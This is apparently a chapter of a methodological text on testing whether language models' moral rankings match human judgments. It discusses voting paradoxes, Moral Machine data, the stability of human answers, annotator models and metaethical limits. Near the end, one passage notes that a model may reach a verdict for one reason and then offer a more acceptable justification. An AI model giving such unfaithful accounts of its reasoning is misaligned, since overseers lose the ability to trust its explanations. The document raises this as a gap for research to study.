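Majorities of 2 to 1 prefer the whistleblower to the loyal friend, the loyal friend to the volunteer, and the volunteer to the whistleblower, so there is no majority ranking. This is Condorcet's paradox, which came up earlier with models that switch between orders. Chawla and colleagues recount that Ramon Llull had already described it in the thirteenth century in his writings on church elections.

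A fitted ranking doesn't show the cycle. Each option wins three of its six votes, so the Bradley-Terry model gives all three equal ratings. That looks like indifference, although a majority prefers one option in every pair. If a fourth person with Ana's order joined, the ratings would put the whistleblower first and the volunteer last, and the result would look like any ordinary ranking.

If all six orders of three profiles were equally common, the majority preferences of three people drawn at random would form a cycle about 6% of the time, and those of a very large group about 9% of the time. Real people share many views, so cycles should be rarer. But a ranking of 160 profiles contains 669,920 sets of three, so even if only one in a thousand formed a cycle, there would be about 670 cycles.

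### Two rules, two winners

Even without a cycle, the order can depend on how the researcher combines the votes. Suppose five people rank the same three characters:

- Three people: whistleblower, loyal friend, volunteer
- Two people: loyal friend, volunteer, whistleblower

The whistleblower beats each of the others by 3 to 2, so a rule that follows majorities puts the whistleblower first. Win rates give a different answer:

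| | Against whistleblower | Against loyal friend | Against volunteer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Loyal friend | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Volunteer | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The loyal friend now comes first, because everyone prefers the loyal friend to the volunteer. Ranking by average win rate is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule that gives each option points for its place in each voter's order. When every pair gets the same number of votes, the Bradley-Terry model produces the same order as the win rates. The Kemeny-Young method, which picks the order that contradicts the fewest votes, puts the whistleblower first.

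If the researcher drops the volunteer from the test, the whistleblower ranks first under every rule. The human order of two items can therefore depend on which other items are in the study. The mismatch over homicide and rape in Thurstone's study could have arisen this way even if his votes were perfectly reliable.

### Three patterns in people's choices

Chawla and colleagues fitted their mixture of several orders to human choices from the Moral Machine as well as to language models' choices. They used dilemmas that set one character against one other, with 50 kinds of character in all. The fit divided the human choices into three components:

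| Share of choices | Tends to save | Tends to sacrifice |
|---|---|---|
| 59% | Children, pregnant women | Executives, criminals |
| 26% | Law-abiding, high-status people such as doctors and executives | Children, pregnant women |
| 15% | No published description | No published description |

A combined ranking would hide this split. Suppose choices in the largest component favor saving a child over an executive 90% of the time, those in the next component 10% of the time, and those in the smallest 50% of the time. Overall, 63% of choices would favor the child, which looks like a mild preference even though 85% of the choices would come from components that strongly favor one side or the other.

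The 59% and 26% are shares of choices, not of people. The method uses only counts of how often each character beat each other character, and these counts don't show which answers came from the same person. They could come from three camps of people or from a single population in which everyone sometimes protects the vulnerable and sometimes protects status. The tests on held-out pairs covered only the language models, and Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has independently validated the components.

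The study of 140 moral statements in the previous section did follow individuals, and it also found three typical rankings, though among only 35 people. Neither study is strong enough to establish how many moral outlooks people have, but both are reasons to check for more than one before treating an average as everyone's view.

The choice of reference can also change which model looks most human. Gemma 4 31B's ranking correlated at 0.68 with the largest human component and at about zero with the smallest. It agrees fairly well with the most common human pattern, but saying it agrees with people in general would be misleading.

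### Differences between countries

In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) calculated the nine effects described in the previous section separately for 130 countries and found three broad clusters of countries with similar results. The Western cluster includes North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster consists mainly of Latin American countries and some countries with French influence.

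The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. The Southern cluster also had a weaker preference for sparing humans over pets. The preference for sparing people who cross legally was about equally strong in all three clusters.

These are mostly differences in how strong each preference is, so people in different clusters may agree that a child should be saved over an old man when nothing else differs. They are more likely to disagree when two considerations conflict, such as when the child is crossing illegally and the old man is crossing legally.

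A worldwide average also depends on who took part. Suppose the effect of youth is 0.6 in one country and 0.3 in another, and the effect of legality is 0.4 in both. If 80% of the answers come from the first country, the average effect of youth is 0.54 and youth outranks legality. If only 20% do, the average falls to 0.36 and legality outranks youth, although nobody's views have changed. The Moral Machine's users chose to visit a website, so its worldwide averages don't weight countries by population or by any other deliberate rule.

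### An option to treat people equally

A forced choice can also create a ranking that most participants would reject. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain how self-driving cars should be programmed. One randomly chosen group had to say, for example, whether a car should kill men to save women or the reverse. The other group could also answer that the car should treat both equally.

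When forced to choose, 87.7% of respondents saved women, but 97.9% chose equal treatment when it was available. Indifferent people would have split about evenly in the forced choice, so most respondents seem to have a leaning that they don't want a car to act on.

In their *Reply to* Bigman and Gray, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues object that the first two answers mention killing while "treat equally" doesn't, which makes it more attractive. Bigman and Gray had partly addressed this in a second study, where the third option was for the car to decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions, but 92.6% still wanted cars to ignore gender and 84.7% wanted them to ignore status. The main exception was lawfulness, where 53.1% preferred to spare people who obeyed the law.

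Awad and colleagues also let Moral Machine users move a slider for each of the nine factors after making 13 choices, with equal treatment at the midpoint. Slider responses from 585,531 users confirmed strong preferences for saving humans, more lives, younger people and those crossing legally. The midpoint was the most common position for four factors on which the forced choices had shown only weak preferences, including sex and fitness. Only the result for social status clearly changed, from a preference for high-status people in the forced choices to equal treatment on the slider.

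The sliders are weaker support for the forced choices than they appear. Each slider started near the position implied by the user's earlier choices, so some of the agreement may come from users barely moving it. The result for status is more convincing because users had to move the slider away from its starting position to produce it.

The two methods' results differ most on age. About 80% of Bigman and Gray's participants wanted cars to treat children and elderly people equally, while the slider responses showed a clear preference for the young. Awad and colleagues acknowledge that people may not yet have a single, settled preference for either method to measure.

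If a model and a human sample agree when forced to choose, that is evidence about forced choices, not evidence that either would endorse the resulting order. A model that refuses to rank men and women could be closer to what most people want than one that reproduces their 87.7% preference for women in forced choices. To find out, researchers would have to let both people and models choose to treat men and women equally.

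### Do people repeat their own answers?

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, asked 288 people about six dilemmas in which killing one person would save five. Participants answered on a seven-point scale and judged the same dilemmas again about a week later. On one well-known dilemma, 10% switched sides, and on another, 20% did. Those who switched on the second dilemma moved by an average of 3.4 points, so most made more than a small shift across the midpoint.

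The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.66. Studies of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which asks about general moral statements, have found correlations between 0.46 and 0.82, so the dilemmas don't seem unusually unstable. A related study, Rehren's *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, found that changes in people's judgments were not easily explained by their reconsidering for good reasons.

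Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, tested repetition more intensively. Participants took part in up to ten sessions over two weeks, deciding which of two patients should get a kidney. In the larger of two studies, which had 52 people in its analysis, six pairs of patients appeared twice in every session. People gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time on the three easy pairs, and 86% to 88% of the time on the three difficult ones.

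Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main cause. People took longer over answers that went against their usual choice, and they were less consistent when their other answers implied that they valued the two patients about equally.

The near-even split on one difficult pair of patients came more from lasting differences between people than from people contradicting themselves. The first patient would gain 10 years of life and had waited five years, while the second would gain 20 years and had waited three. They also differed in weight, dependents and working hours. The first patient was favored in 52.9% of answers, but the average participant gave their own more common answer 86.4% of the time. Someone who answered by flipping a coin 20 times would get about 59% on that measure. A single ranking could match at most 53% of the answers on this pair, while a separate prediction for each person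 could match about 86%.

Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate statistical model to each person's answers in each session and used it to predict all 5.76 million possible pairs. With one type of model, the predictions from two of a person's sessions matched for 79.6% of pairs on average. For an artificial participant who always followed the same rule, 88.6% matched. Fitting a model to so few answers therefore explains some of the inconsistency, and changes in how people decided probably explain much of the rest.

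In a large sample, random changes of mind mostly cancel out, but they still pull the vote toward an even split. If 70% of people usually favor one item and everyone goes against their usual answer 14% of the time, a single survey will show about 64% favoring it. Researchers can estimate this effect by repeating some of the contrasts with the same participants a week later, with the sides swapped.

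### Reporting results by group

When people disagree, the simplest response is to compare the model with several groups of people instead of one average. Galarnyk, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?*, did this with 11 models and 400 short statements of social norms. A hundred people in the United States estimated how many others would agree with the statements, choosing from five ranges. Each statement was answered by 50 of them. For each demographic group, the researchers took the most common answer and counted how many steps away the model's answer was.

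Nine of the 11 models were closest to people aged 18 to 29. Eight were closest to people earning $75,000 to $100,000, which Galarnyk and colleagues interpret as a tilt toward the affluent. But the other three, including GPT-4o, were closest to people earning under $30,000, so there is no simple pattern by income.

Reporting agreement by group can show that a model matches some people much better than others, but each group's figure comes from fewer people. Splitting 100 people by two sexes, four age bands and four income bands would leave about three in each combination. A small group's most common answer is more affected by chance, so a model may seem closest to a group partly because that group is large.

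The method also replaces one average with several, and people within a group may still disagree. Krippendorff's alpha for the 100 participants was −0.032, so their agreement was no better than chance. They were also estimating what other people think rather than giving their own moral judgments. Age or income may have little to do with the moral division that matters. Grouping people by their moral answers could work better, but researchers would need to form the groups from one set of contrasts and test the model on another.

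### Comparing vote shares

Another approach keeps the division and asks whether the model reproduces it. Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, collected 1,618 personal dilemmas from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they behaved badly. Each dilemma had about 32 human verdicts on average. The team asked each model for as many verdicts as people had given and calculated

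$$\Delta_i = \left|P_i^{\text{human}} - P_i^{\text{model}}\right|,$$

where each $P_i$ is the share of verdicts that call the behavior in dilemma $i$ acceptable. If 60% of people and 90% of the model's answers call it acceptable, the gap is 0.30.

The average gap was 0.25 for the best single models, from OpenAI, and 0.22 for a "council" that drew its answers from several models. Models came close to people when people largely agreed, but on the most divided dilemmas the gap rose to about 0.34 for the OpenAI models and 0.30 for the council.

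Part of that rise would occur even if a model always gave the majority's answer, because the gap would be 0.05 when 95% of people agree and 0.45 when 55% do. Sampling error also adds to the gap. Even if a model matched the population exactly, two samples of 32 verdicts would differ by about 0.10 on average when the population is evenly split and by about 0.04 when 95% agree. Reporting both baselines would make the gaps easier to interpret.

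The human reference also has problems. Commenters on a public forum can read one another's verdicts, so their answers may not be independent. People judged the original posts, while the models judged versions that GPT-4o-mini had rewritten so that they no longer resembled posts from the forum. The team checked that readers understood the main facts equally well in both versions, but readers might still judge the two versions differently.

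Comparing vote shares does not show how each person's answers to different dilemmas are related. Two dilemmas can each split people 60 to 40 whether the same people are in the minority both times or the minorities are largely different people.

Matching the human vote share also doesn't determine what a model should say to one user. If people split 60 to 40 and a model reproduces that split, four users in ten will receive the minority verdict, and they may not learn that opinion is divided. A model could report the split instead, but that would test its knowledge of public opinion rather than its own choices.

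### Estimating people's reliability and the right labels together

A third approach treats the correct answer as unknown and estimates it along with each annotator's tendency to make mistakes. In *Beyond Human Judgment*, Skorski and Landowska (2025) applied it to more than 250,000 annotations by nearly 700 people, who had marked whether tweets, news extracts and Reddit comments expressed moral concerns such as care or loyalty.

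If text $i$ has the true label $z_i$ and annotator $j$ gave it the label $y_{ij}$, then

$$P(z_i = k \mid \text{annotations}) \propto \pi_k \prod_j \theta_{jk,\,y_{ij}}.$$

Here $\pi_k$ is how common label $k$ is, and $\theta_{jk,y}$ is the probability that annotator $j$ answers $y$ when the true label is $k$. The method estimates these quantities together from all the annotations.

In an invented example, 30% of texts express care. Each annotator notices it in half of those texts and wrongly reports it in 5% of the others. One annotator says that a text expresses care and two say that it doesn't. The weight for "care" is 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.0375, and the weight for "no care" is 0.7 × 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.0316. The probability that the text expresses care is 54%, even though most of the annotators said it doesn't. A "yes" counts for more than a "no" because these annotators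 miss care far more often than they wrongly report it.

Skorski and Landowska then added each language model as another annotator. The models typically ranked in the top quarter of annotators. They missed 19.4% of the moral content on average, compared with 52.7% for people, but raised more false alarms (16.1% against 10.1%).

These error rates depend on the assumption that each text has one true label. That is fairly plausible when the question is whether a tweet expresses concern about harm, but much less plausible when it is whether a rescuer with a small fault is better than someone with two good deeds. For that second kind of question, the method would tend to count a consistent minority's answers as errors, as the quality scores described earlier would. The method's probabilities express uncertainty about which answer is correct, but they are easy to misread as the share of people who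 gave each answer. An answer can have a 60% probability of being correct when far more or far fewer than 60% of people gave it.

Researchers could extend the approach by giving each group its own true ranking while still allowing for mistakes. To distinguish a minority view from carelessness, they would need many answers from each person and preferably some repeated questions. Having each participant judge five contrasts once would not provide enough information.

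### A partial ranking

People may agree on part of a ranking but not all of it. In the larger kidney study, more than 99% of answers favored the same patient on each of the three easy pairs, and people almost always gave the same answer when asked again. On the difficult pairs, the majorities were 53%, 63% and 72%. A researcher could include only pairs with a majority of more than 75%, which would rank the patients in each easy pair and leave the difficult pairs unranked.

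Requiring a large majority also rules out short cycles. A person with a consistent order can agree with at most two of the three steps in a cycle of three, so the three vote shares add up to at most 200% and can't all exceed two thirds. The limit for a cycle of $n$ items is $(n-1)/n$, which is 75% for four items, so longer cycles remain possible. This reasoning assumes that the same people judge every pair.

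A partial ranking can support a claim that a model gets the widely shared judgments right, but it can't settle claims about small gaps. None of the five extremity contrasts in the Moral Composition Arena had a majority above 72%, so a partial ranking would leave all of them out.

### When a single decision is necessary

Some decisions require a single answer even when people disagree. A hospital with one kidney must choose a patient, and a carmaker must decide how its cars will behave before it sells them. Awad and colleagues argue that policymakers should know what the public prefers before making such decisions, partly to anticipate which ones will cause outrage. A single aggregate ranking is a reasonable reference for a model used for these decisions, because the test is how closely the model follows a group's collective choice.

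Following the majority also satisfies the most people on any one decision, but the same people may lose every time. If 40% of people are always in the minority, picking at random in proportion to the votes would give them their way in four decisions out of ten, but would disappoint more people overall.

Before seeing the model's results, researchers who use an aggregate should decide whose votes count, how to weight countries or groups, whether people may answer "equal", and which rule combines the votes. These choices can change how closely the model appears to match people. An aggregate is less necessary for a chatbot advising one person than for a hospital, since different users don't have to receive the same answer.

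## Does agreement with people show that a ranking is morally right?

A ranking has descriptive validity if it matches how people judge, and normative validity if the items it places higher are morally better. Human choices can't establish normative validity without a further premise that links people's judgments to what is right (see the first section).

LaCroix and Luccioni (2022), in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics*, argue that researchers leave out a moral premise when they treat closeness to the Moral Machine's human averages as a test of ethics. Those averages only describe what people chose. Concluding from them alone that a car ought to choose the same way derives an "ought" from an "is". LaCroix and Luccioni trace this objection to the philosopher David Hume.

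To infer that a ranking is morally right from its agreement with people's judgments, we need a premise linking such agreement to moral rightness. The premise could be about majorities, people who have reflected, experts or fair procedures. Adding it can make the argument valid, but the conclusion is only as secure as the premise, and some philosophers doubt that any version of it is adequate.

### Agreement can copy an error

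In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) compare predicting moral judgments with predicting how people answer math questions. A system that predicted those answers perfectly would reproduce common mistakes, such as the belief that dividing a number always makes it smaller.

Something similar can happen with moral choices. In *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman described a disease that would kill 800 people if nobody acted. One program would save 200 of them. The other had a one in four chance of saving all 800 and would otherwise save nobody. Some participants read how many people would be saved, and others read how many would die. A second scenario, about a nuclear meltdown, had the same structure.

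Across both scenarios, 32% of philosophers chose the gamble when the text described lives saved, and 79% chose it when the text described deaths. A model that always took the certain option would agree with 68% of them under the first wording and 21% under the second. If the two wordings describe the same choice, at least one of the majorities is wrong.

One possible defense is that people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which would mean the wordings aren't equivalent. Schwitzgebel and Cushman doubt this, partly because the wording affected people's answers less in the second scenario they read, even though the phrases were the same.

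A little arithmetic shows what agreement implies about correctness. Suppose every contrast has a right answer, the human majority gives it in a share $h$ of contrasts, and the model agrees with the majority in a share $a$. The share that the model gets right must then lie between

$$|a + h - 1| \quad \text{and} \quad 1 - |a - h|.$$

If the majority is right 80% of the time, the possible range is:

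| Agreement with the majority | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | 80% |
| 90% | 70% | 90% |
| 80% | 60% | 100% |
| 50% | 30% | 70% |

A model that always agrees with the majority copies all its errors. A model that agrees 80% of the time could be right about everything, if it disagrees only where the majority is wrong, but it could also be right only 60% of the time. The agreement rate doesn't show which is the case, and it doesn't reveal $h$ either.

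A model's disagreement with people can be a correction, but showing that it is one takes a separate argument. In the Moral Machine comparisons, the effect for saving fit people over unfit people was 0.2 for human respondents, −0.1 for GPT-4o and −0.5 for Claude 3 Opus. Both models differ from the respondents in the same direction. If fitness is morally irrelevant, the right effect is zero, so GPT-4o would be closer to it than the respondents are, while Claude 3 Opus would be further away because it strongly favors unfit people.

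A researcher who suspects that a model is right where it disagrees with people should first rule out more ordinary explanations, such as the model's preference for one answer label or a misreading like PaLM 2's mistake about which choice killed fewer people. The researcher should then give participants the argument for the model's answer and see whether they change their minds. Another group should get an equally well-written argument for the opposite answer, since good writing alone may persuade people.

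### Using the majority as a practical reference

Researchers can avoid the problem by making no claim about correctness. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) compares models with a majority of human annotators but treats the majority as "a pragmatic comparison point".

Comparing a model's ranking with human votes is sensible because it requires no moral theory and can reveal serious failures. If a model ranks a poisoner above a rescuer and almost everyone disagrees, the most likely explanation is a fault in the model or the test. Developers also have good reason to find out when a product will make choices that most of its users reject.

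A practical reference can easily become a standard of conduct. Talat, Blix and colleagues make this objection in *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) to Delphi, a model trained on human moral judgments. Its developers presented it as descriptive, but it answers new questions with verdicts such as "you shouldn't". Talat and colleagues argue that such a verdict prescribes what to do, whatever data it came from. Even a perfect Delphi would only imitate the population that supplied its training data.

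The human answers may not be moral judgments. Delphi's verdict on drinking soy milk with a soy allergy is "It's bad". That is reasonable health advice, but drinking the milk doesn't make someone a worse person. A model could match people's answers on many such items without matching their moral views.

Participants can also have a stake in the answer. LaCroix and Luccioni point out that car buyers may prefer a car that always protects its passengers, even if swerving into a barrier to spare five pedestrians would be right. A carmaker that follows its customers' judgments would then have a commercial reason to call the wrong choice ethical.

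### Judgments made after reflection

The political philosopher John Rawls gave special weight to what he called considered judgments, which people make when they are calm and confident and have nothing to gain from the answer. In his method of reflective equilibrium, people compare these judgments with general principles and revise one or the other until they fit together.

We have better reason to trust the answers people give after reflection than the results of a quick vote. Reflection removes some known causes of error and lets people correct themselves without deferring to an outside authority. Someone who sees that they chose a gamble under one wording of a problem and the certain option under another has a reason to revise at least one answer. A validation study could point out such contradictions to participants, present arguments on both sides and collect their final judgments some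 days later.

People can reflect carefully and still be wrong. Someone who starts from the belief that foreigners' lives count for less could bring every judgment and principle into line with it. Two people who start from different beliefs may also reach different rankings after careful reflection, and then reflection alone can't determine which ranking is right.

The evidence on brief reflection is discouraging. Schwitzgebel and Cushman gave participants two trolley problems in random order. In one, called Switch, a person diverts a runaway boxcar from five people onto a track where it kills one. In the other, the person saves the five by pushing someone into the boxcar's path or dropping them through a trapdoor. Half the participants had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering and were told to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case.

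These participants took about twice as long to answer, and reflection changed their judgments. They gave the two cases the same rating less often than the others did (39% against 54%). But the order of the cases and the wording of the disease and meltdown scenarios affected them about as much as they affected everyone else. Rawls had in mind much more reflection than a pause of a minute or so, so the result is stronger evidence against adding a short delay to a survey than against his method.

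### Expert judgment

In medicine or engineering, people usually defer to those with training. Moral philosophers spend years examining arguments, drawing distinctions and looking for counterexamples, so we can reasonably hope that they also judge moral cases better than people without that training.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman found no sign that training protects philosophers from the effects of order or wording. They compared 497 people who had graduate degrees in philosophy with 921 who had them in other subjects, and the effects were about the same size in both groups. Their earlier study, *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), also found order effects of similar size in philosophers and comparison groups.

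Specializing in ethics didn't reduce the effect of order either. Among philosophy professors who specialized in ethics, 26% gave the two trolley cases the same rating when Switch came first, and 56% did when it came second. The shift for other philosophers was smaller, from 42% to 52%, but the comparison included only 99 specialists, and the difference between the groups could be due to chance.

The earlier study also found that the order of the cases influenced which general principles philosophers accepted afterwards. One was the doctrine of double effect, which holds that killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing them as a side effect. In the later study, 59% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine when Switch came first and 62% when it came second, so the finding did not replicate.

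Philosophers may still be better than other people at ethics despite these results. Two groups can be equally sensitive to order while one is more often right. The studies also tested quick judgments about strange cases, whereas philosophers' main skill may be building and criticizing arguments over months.

Kilov and colleagues came closer to testing that skill. They asked philosophers and lay people to write answers about 12 new moral scenarios, identifying what mattered morally, how much, and why. They then had 586 people compare pairs of answers without being told to favor any type of author. The philosophers' answers did no better than the lay people's on any of five questions about quality.

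This is weak evidence against expertise, because the judges were also lay people and might not recognize a better argument. For each scenario, the researchers picked the best answer from each group, out of about three by philosophers and four to six by lay people, which could also have narrowed the gap. The comparison included only nine philosophers' answers.

Deciding which experts to ask is a more basic problem. Some utilitarians, who judge acts by their consequences, would push one person to save five, while followers of Immanuel Kant would object to using that person as a means. About 40% of the philosophers in the later study did not endorse the doctrine of double effect. A researcher could therefore change the "expert" ranking by choosing a different panel. To treat a panel as a source of moral truth, the researcher would need evidence that its members judge reliably. Checking their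 judgments against known right answers can't provide that evidence if the panel is supposed to supply those answers.

### A fair procedure

People who disagree about what is right may still agree on how to decide. In his later work, Rawls asked how people with different moral and religious views could cooperate on terms that each could reasonably accept. A decision reached fairly can have authority even over people who think it is wrong, as many voters accept when their candidate loses an election.

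Talat and colleagues describe ethics as an open-ended process in which people form norms and change them through debate and dissent. An average of survey answers leaves this process out, because the participants don't hear one another, answer objections or propose options that the researcher hadn't thought of. The average also reflects opinion at only one moment, when the people who later change a norm may still be a small minority.

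On this view, validation would look more like a public consultation than a vote count. People affected by a ranking could inspect it, challenge particular placements and get them changed, and some person or institution would be accountable for the result. Talat and colleagues stress accountability because a model can't be held responsible for its verdicts.

A fair procedure can still produce a wrong answer, just as a fair trial can convict an innocent person. It may also exclude those with the most to lose, such as future generations and animals, who can't take part. Deciding who should have a say, or which objections are reasonable, already requires moral judgment. A procedure can justify adopting a ranking for some purpose even if the ranking isn't morally correct.

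### Can any benchmark supply the right answers?

LaCroix and Luccioni think a benchmark for ethics is impossible. A benchmark needs correct answers to compare a model with, so anyone who builds one for ethics assumes that moral facts exist and that people can know them. Philosophers dispute the first assumption, which is called moral realism. Non-cognitivists hold that moral claims express attitudes and are neither true nor false. Error theorists hold that moral claims are meant to state facts but are all false, because there are no moral facts.

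LaCroix and Luccioni argue that researchers can't take moral realism for granted, though they don't argue that it is false. This is a strong objection to a paper that reports "moral accuracy" without defending its answer key, but it is less damaging to moral criticism in general. Even someone who rejects moral facts can object that a ranking is inconsistent or depends on a false belief about who would die.

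They also argue that moral dilemmas have no right answers by design. Philippa Foot introduced the trolley problem to help people think about abortion through a case on which they had fewer fixed opinions. Dilemmas like this are useful because they bring moral theories and intuitions into conflict, so using them as an answer key misunderstands their purpose. A realist could reply that a question can be useful because it is hard and still have a right answer. The argument also doesn't cover easy contrasts, such as comparing a rescuer with someone who poisons a neighbor's dog.

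Their last argument would apply even if realism were true. No dataset can include every rare situation, so a model might do well on a benchmark and then fail badly in a case nobody anticipated. This is a serious limit, but tests of medical diagnosis have it too, and there are still correct diagnoses. The argument shows that a benchmark can't guarantee ethical behavior, but not that benchmarking ethics is impossible.

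LaCroix and Luccioni recommend talking about values instead of ethics, because this forces researchers to specify which values they mean and whose. Researchers can then judge how well a ranking matches a stated set of values without having to prove that those values are correct.

Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar propose a different standard in *Beyond Verdicts*, their survey of 69 papers. They think that moral ground truth is generally out of reach, outside extreme cases, because reasonable people disagree about most complex moral questions. They would instead ask whether a model is reasonable, which has four parts:

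- its verdicts stay within an acceptable range
- it can justify them with adequate reasons
- it treats similar cases alike
- its mistakes are understandable ones

Snoswell and colleagues found that only 10 of 69 papers assessed whether models' verdicts were reasonable, while 52 compared the verdicts with some reference standard and 28 checked whether they were consistent. They also describe the first part of their own standard as "still untouched", which is hard to reconcile with those 10 papers.

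Reasonableness suits moral rankings because it doesn't require a single correct order. A model could rank the rescuer above or below the rule-keeper and pass, but it would fail if it ranked the poisoner above both. But someone still has to decide where the acceptable range ends, and a range based on current opinion could exclude a view that later turns out to be right. The standard also helps little with small gaps like the extremity premium, since both orders would probably fall within the range.

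### The same verdict for different reasons

People and a model can rank acts the same way for different reasons, which matters if the model's ranking has to apply to new cases. Suppose people rank acts by how badly they betray trust, and a model ranks them by how much harm they do. The two rankings will agree whenever the more harmful act is also the greater betrayal. A test that contains only such pairs will show perfect agreement, but the rankings may differ when one act is a harmless lie to a friend and the other is a careless injury to a stranger.

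Machidon and colleagues compared language models' verdicts and reasons with people's on 500 short moral questions, 100 from each of the five parts of the ETHICS benchmark. Three people from a pool of five answered each question. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the human majority on 88% to 89% of the questions. Four smaller open models matched it on 79% to 86%.

When people or models judged an everyday act wrong, they also chose one or more of ten principles to explain why, such as harm, honesty, promise-keeping and respect. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of principles that two judges chose, their overlap is

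$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|},$$

the number of principles that both chose divided by the number that at least one chose. If one judge chooses harm and promise-keeping and the other chooses harm and respect, the overlap is one in three, or 0.33. The average results were:

| Pair of judges | Overlap in principles |
|---|---|
| Two people | 0.42 |
| A person and a model | 0.35 |
| Two open models | 0.57 |
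| Two frontier models | 0.69 |

A person and a model overlapped slightly less in their reasons than two people did, and even two people usually gave partly different reasons. The 0.35 figure combines all seven models, so it doesn't show how far the three strongest differ from people. The overlap also depends on how many principles each chooses. If a person chooses only harm and a model chooses harm and respect, the overlap is 0.5, even though the model included everything the person did. The high overlap among frontier models is more striking because it suggests that they share a way of explaining moral judgments that people don't share to the same degree.

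People and models differed more clearly on questions about excuses. In one, a driver at a toll booth claims to be exempt from paying cash "because I stole this car". All three people and all the models rejected the excuse, but two of the people called it irrelevant to the duty to pay, while every model called it morally wrong. Across all such questions, the most common classification was "irrelevant" for people (38%) and "morally wrong" for both groups of models (56% to 57%). The models seem to have reacted to the theft rather than to whether the excuse worked.

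The five annotators had a broadly Central European background, and the researchers chose the questions to bring out moral considerations, so these percentages may not hold for other people or questions. The results still show that near-identical verdicts can come with different explanations.

A model may also choose an answer for one reason and then give a more acceptable one, and people can do the same. Of the 69 papers that Snoswell and colleagues surveyed, 33 asked models to justify their verdicts and 27 assessed the quality of the reasoning, but none tested whether the justification was the real basis for the verdict.

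Researchers can test whether a model and people respond to the same features of a case by changing the case instead of asking for explanations. If a model's stated objection is to a broken promise, researchers can remove the promise, keep the harm the same and see whether the model's choice changes. Running the same test on people allows a comparison that doesn't depend on how well either can explain their choices.

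Most tests make the morally relevant features obvious. The description "returning a lost wallet", for example, contains little irrelevant detail. To test whether this helps models, Kilov and colleagues compared six of them with lay people in two experiments. The first used 12 published scenarios, and the second used 12 new ones with irrelevant details and wording that was less morally loaded. Human judges compared the answers in pairs, and the researchers fitted Bradley-Terry ratings to the results.

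On the published scenarios, no model did significantly worse than lay people on any question, and four did better at identifying what mattered morally. GPT-4o had the largest advantage, equivalent to winning about 58% of its comparisons with lay people's answers. On the new scenarios, no model did significantly better at this, and three did worse. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worst, equivalent to winning about 41% of its comparisons.

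The models may have seen the published scenarios in training, or the irrelevant details may have distracted them, and the experiments can't show which. The judges also differed, with most living in North America in the first experiment and in Britain in the second. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may do better. But the result is a reason not to assume that a model that ranks one-line acts as people do would notice the same things in a longer, messier account.

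### What a validation report can claim

The view a researcher takes of moral ground truth determines both the evidence they need and the claim it can support:

| View | Evidence needed | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|
| The majority is a practical reference | Votes from a named population | The ranking predicts this population's choices |
| Reflection makes judgments more trustworthy | Judgments people kept after seeing objections and their own contradictions | The ranking matches these people's considered judgments |
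| Experts judge better | Judgments from a panel, and separate evidence that the panel is reliable | The ranking matches the panel, and is more likely to be right if the panel is reliable |
| A fair procedure settles disagreement | A process that affected people could join and challenge | A named group has legitimately adopted the ranking for a stated purpose |
| No benchmark can supply moral truth | An explicit set of values and the people who hold them | The ranking fits those values |

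Researchers can still argue that a ranking is right, as long as they don't rely on the votes alone. For example, they might defend placing the rescuer above the rule-keeper on the grounds that saving two lives matters far more than having drinks during work hours. Readers could then assess that reason, and the human votes would show how many people reached the same verdict, though not whether they did so for the same reason.
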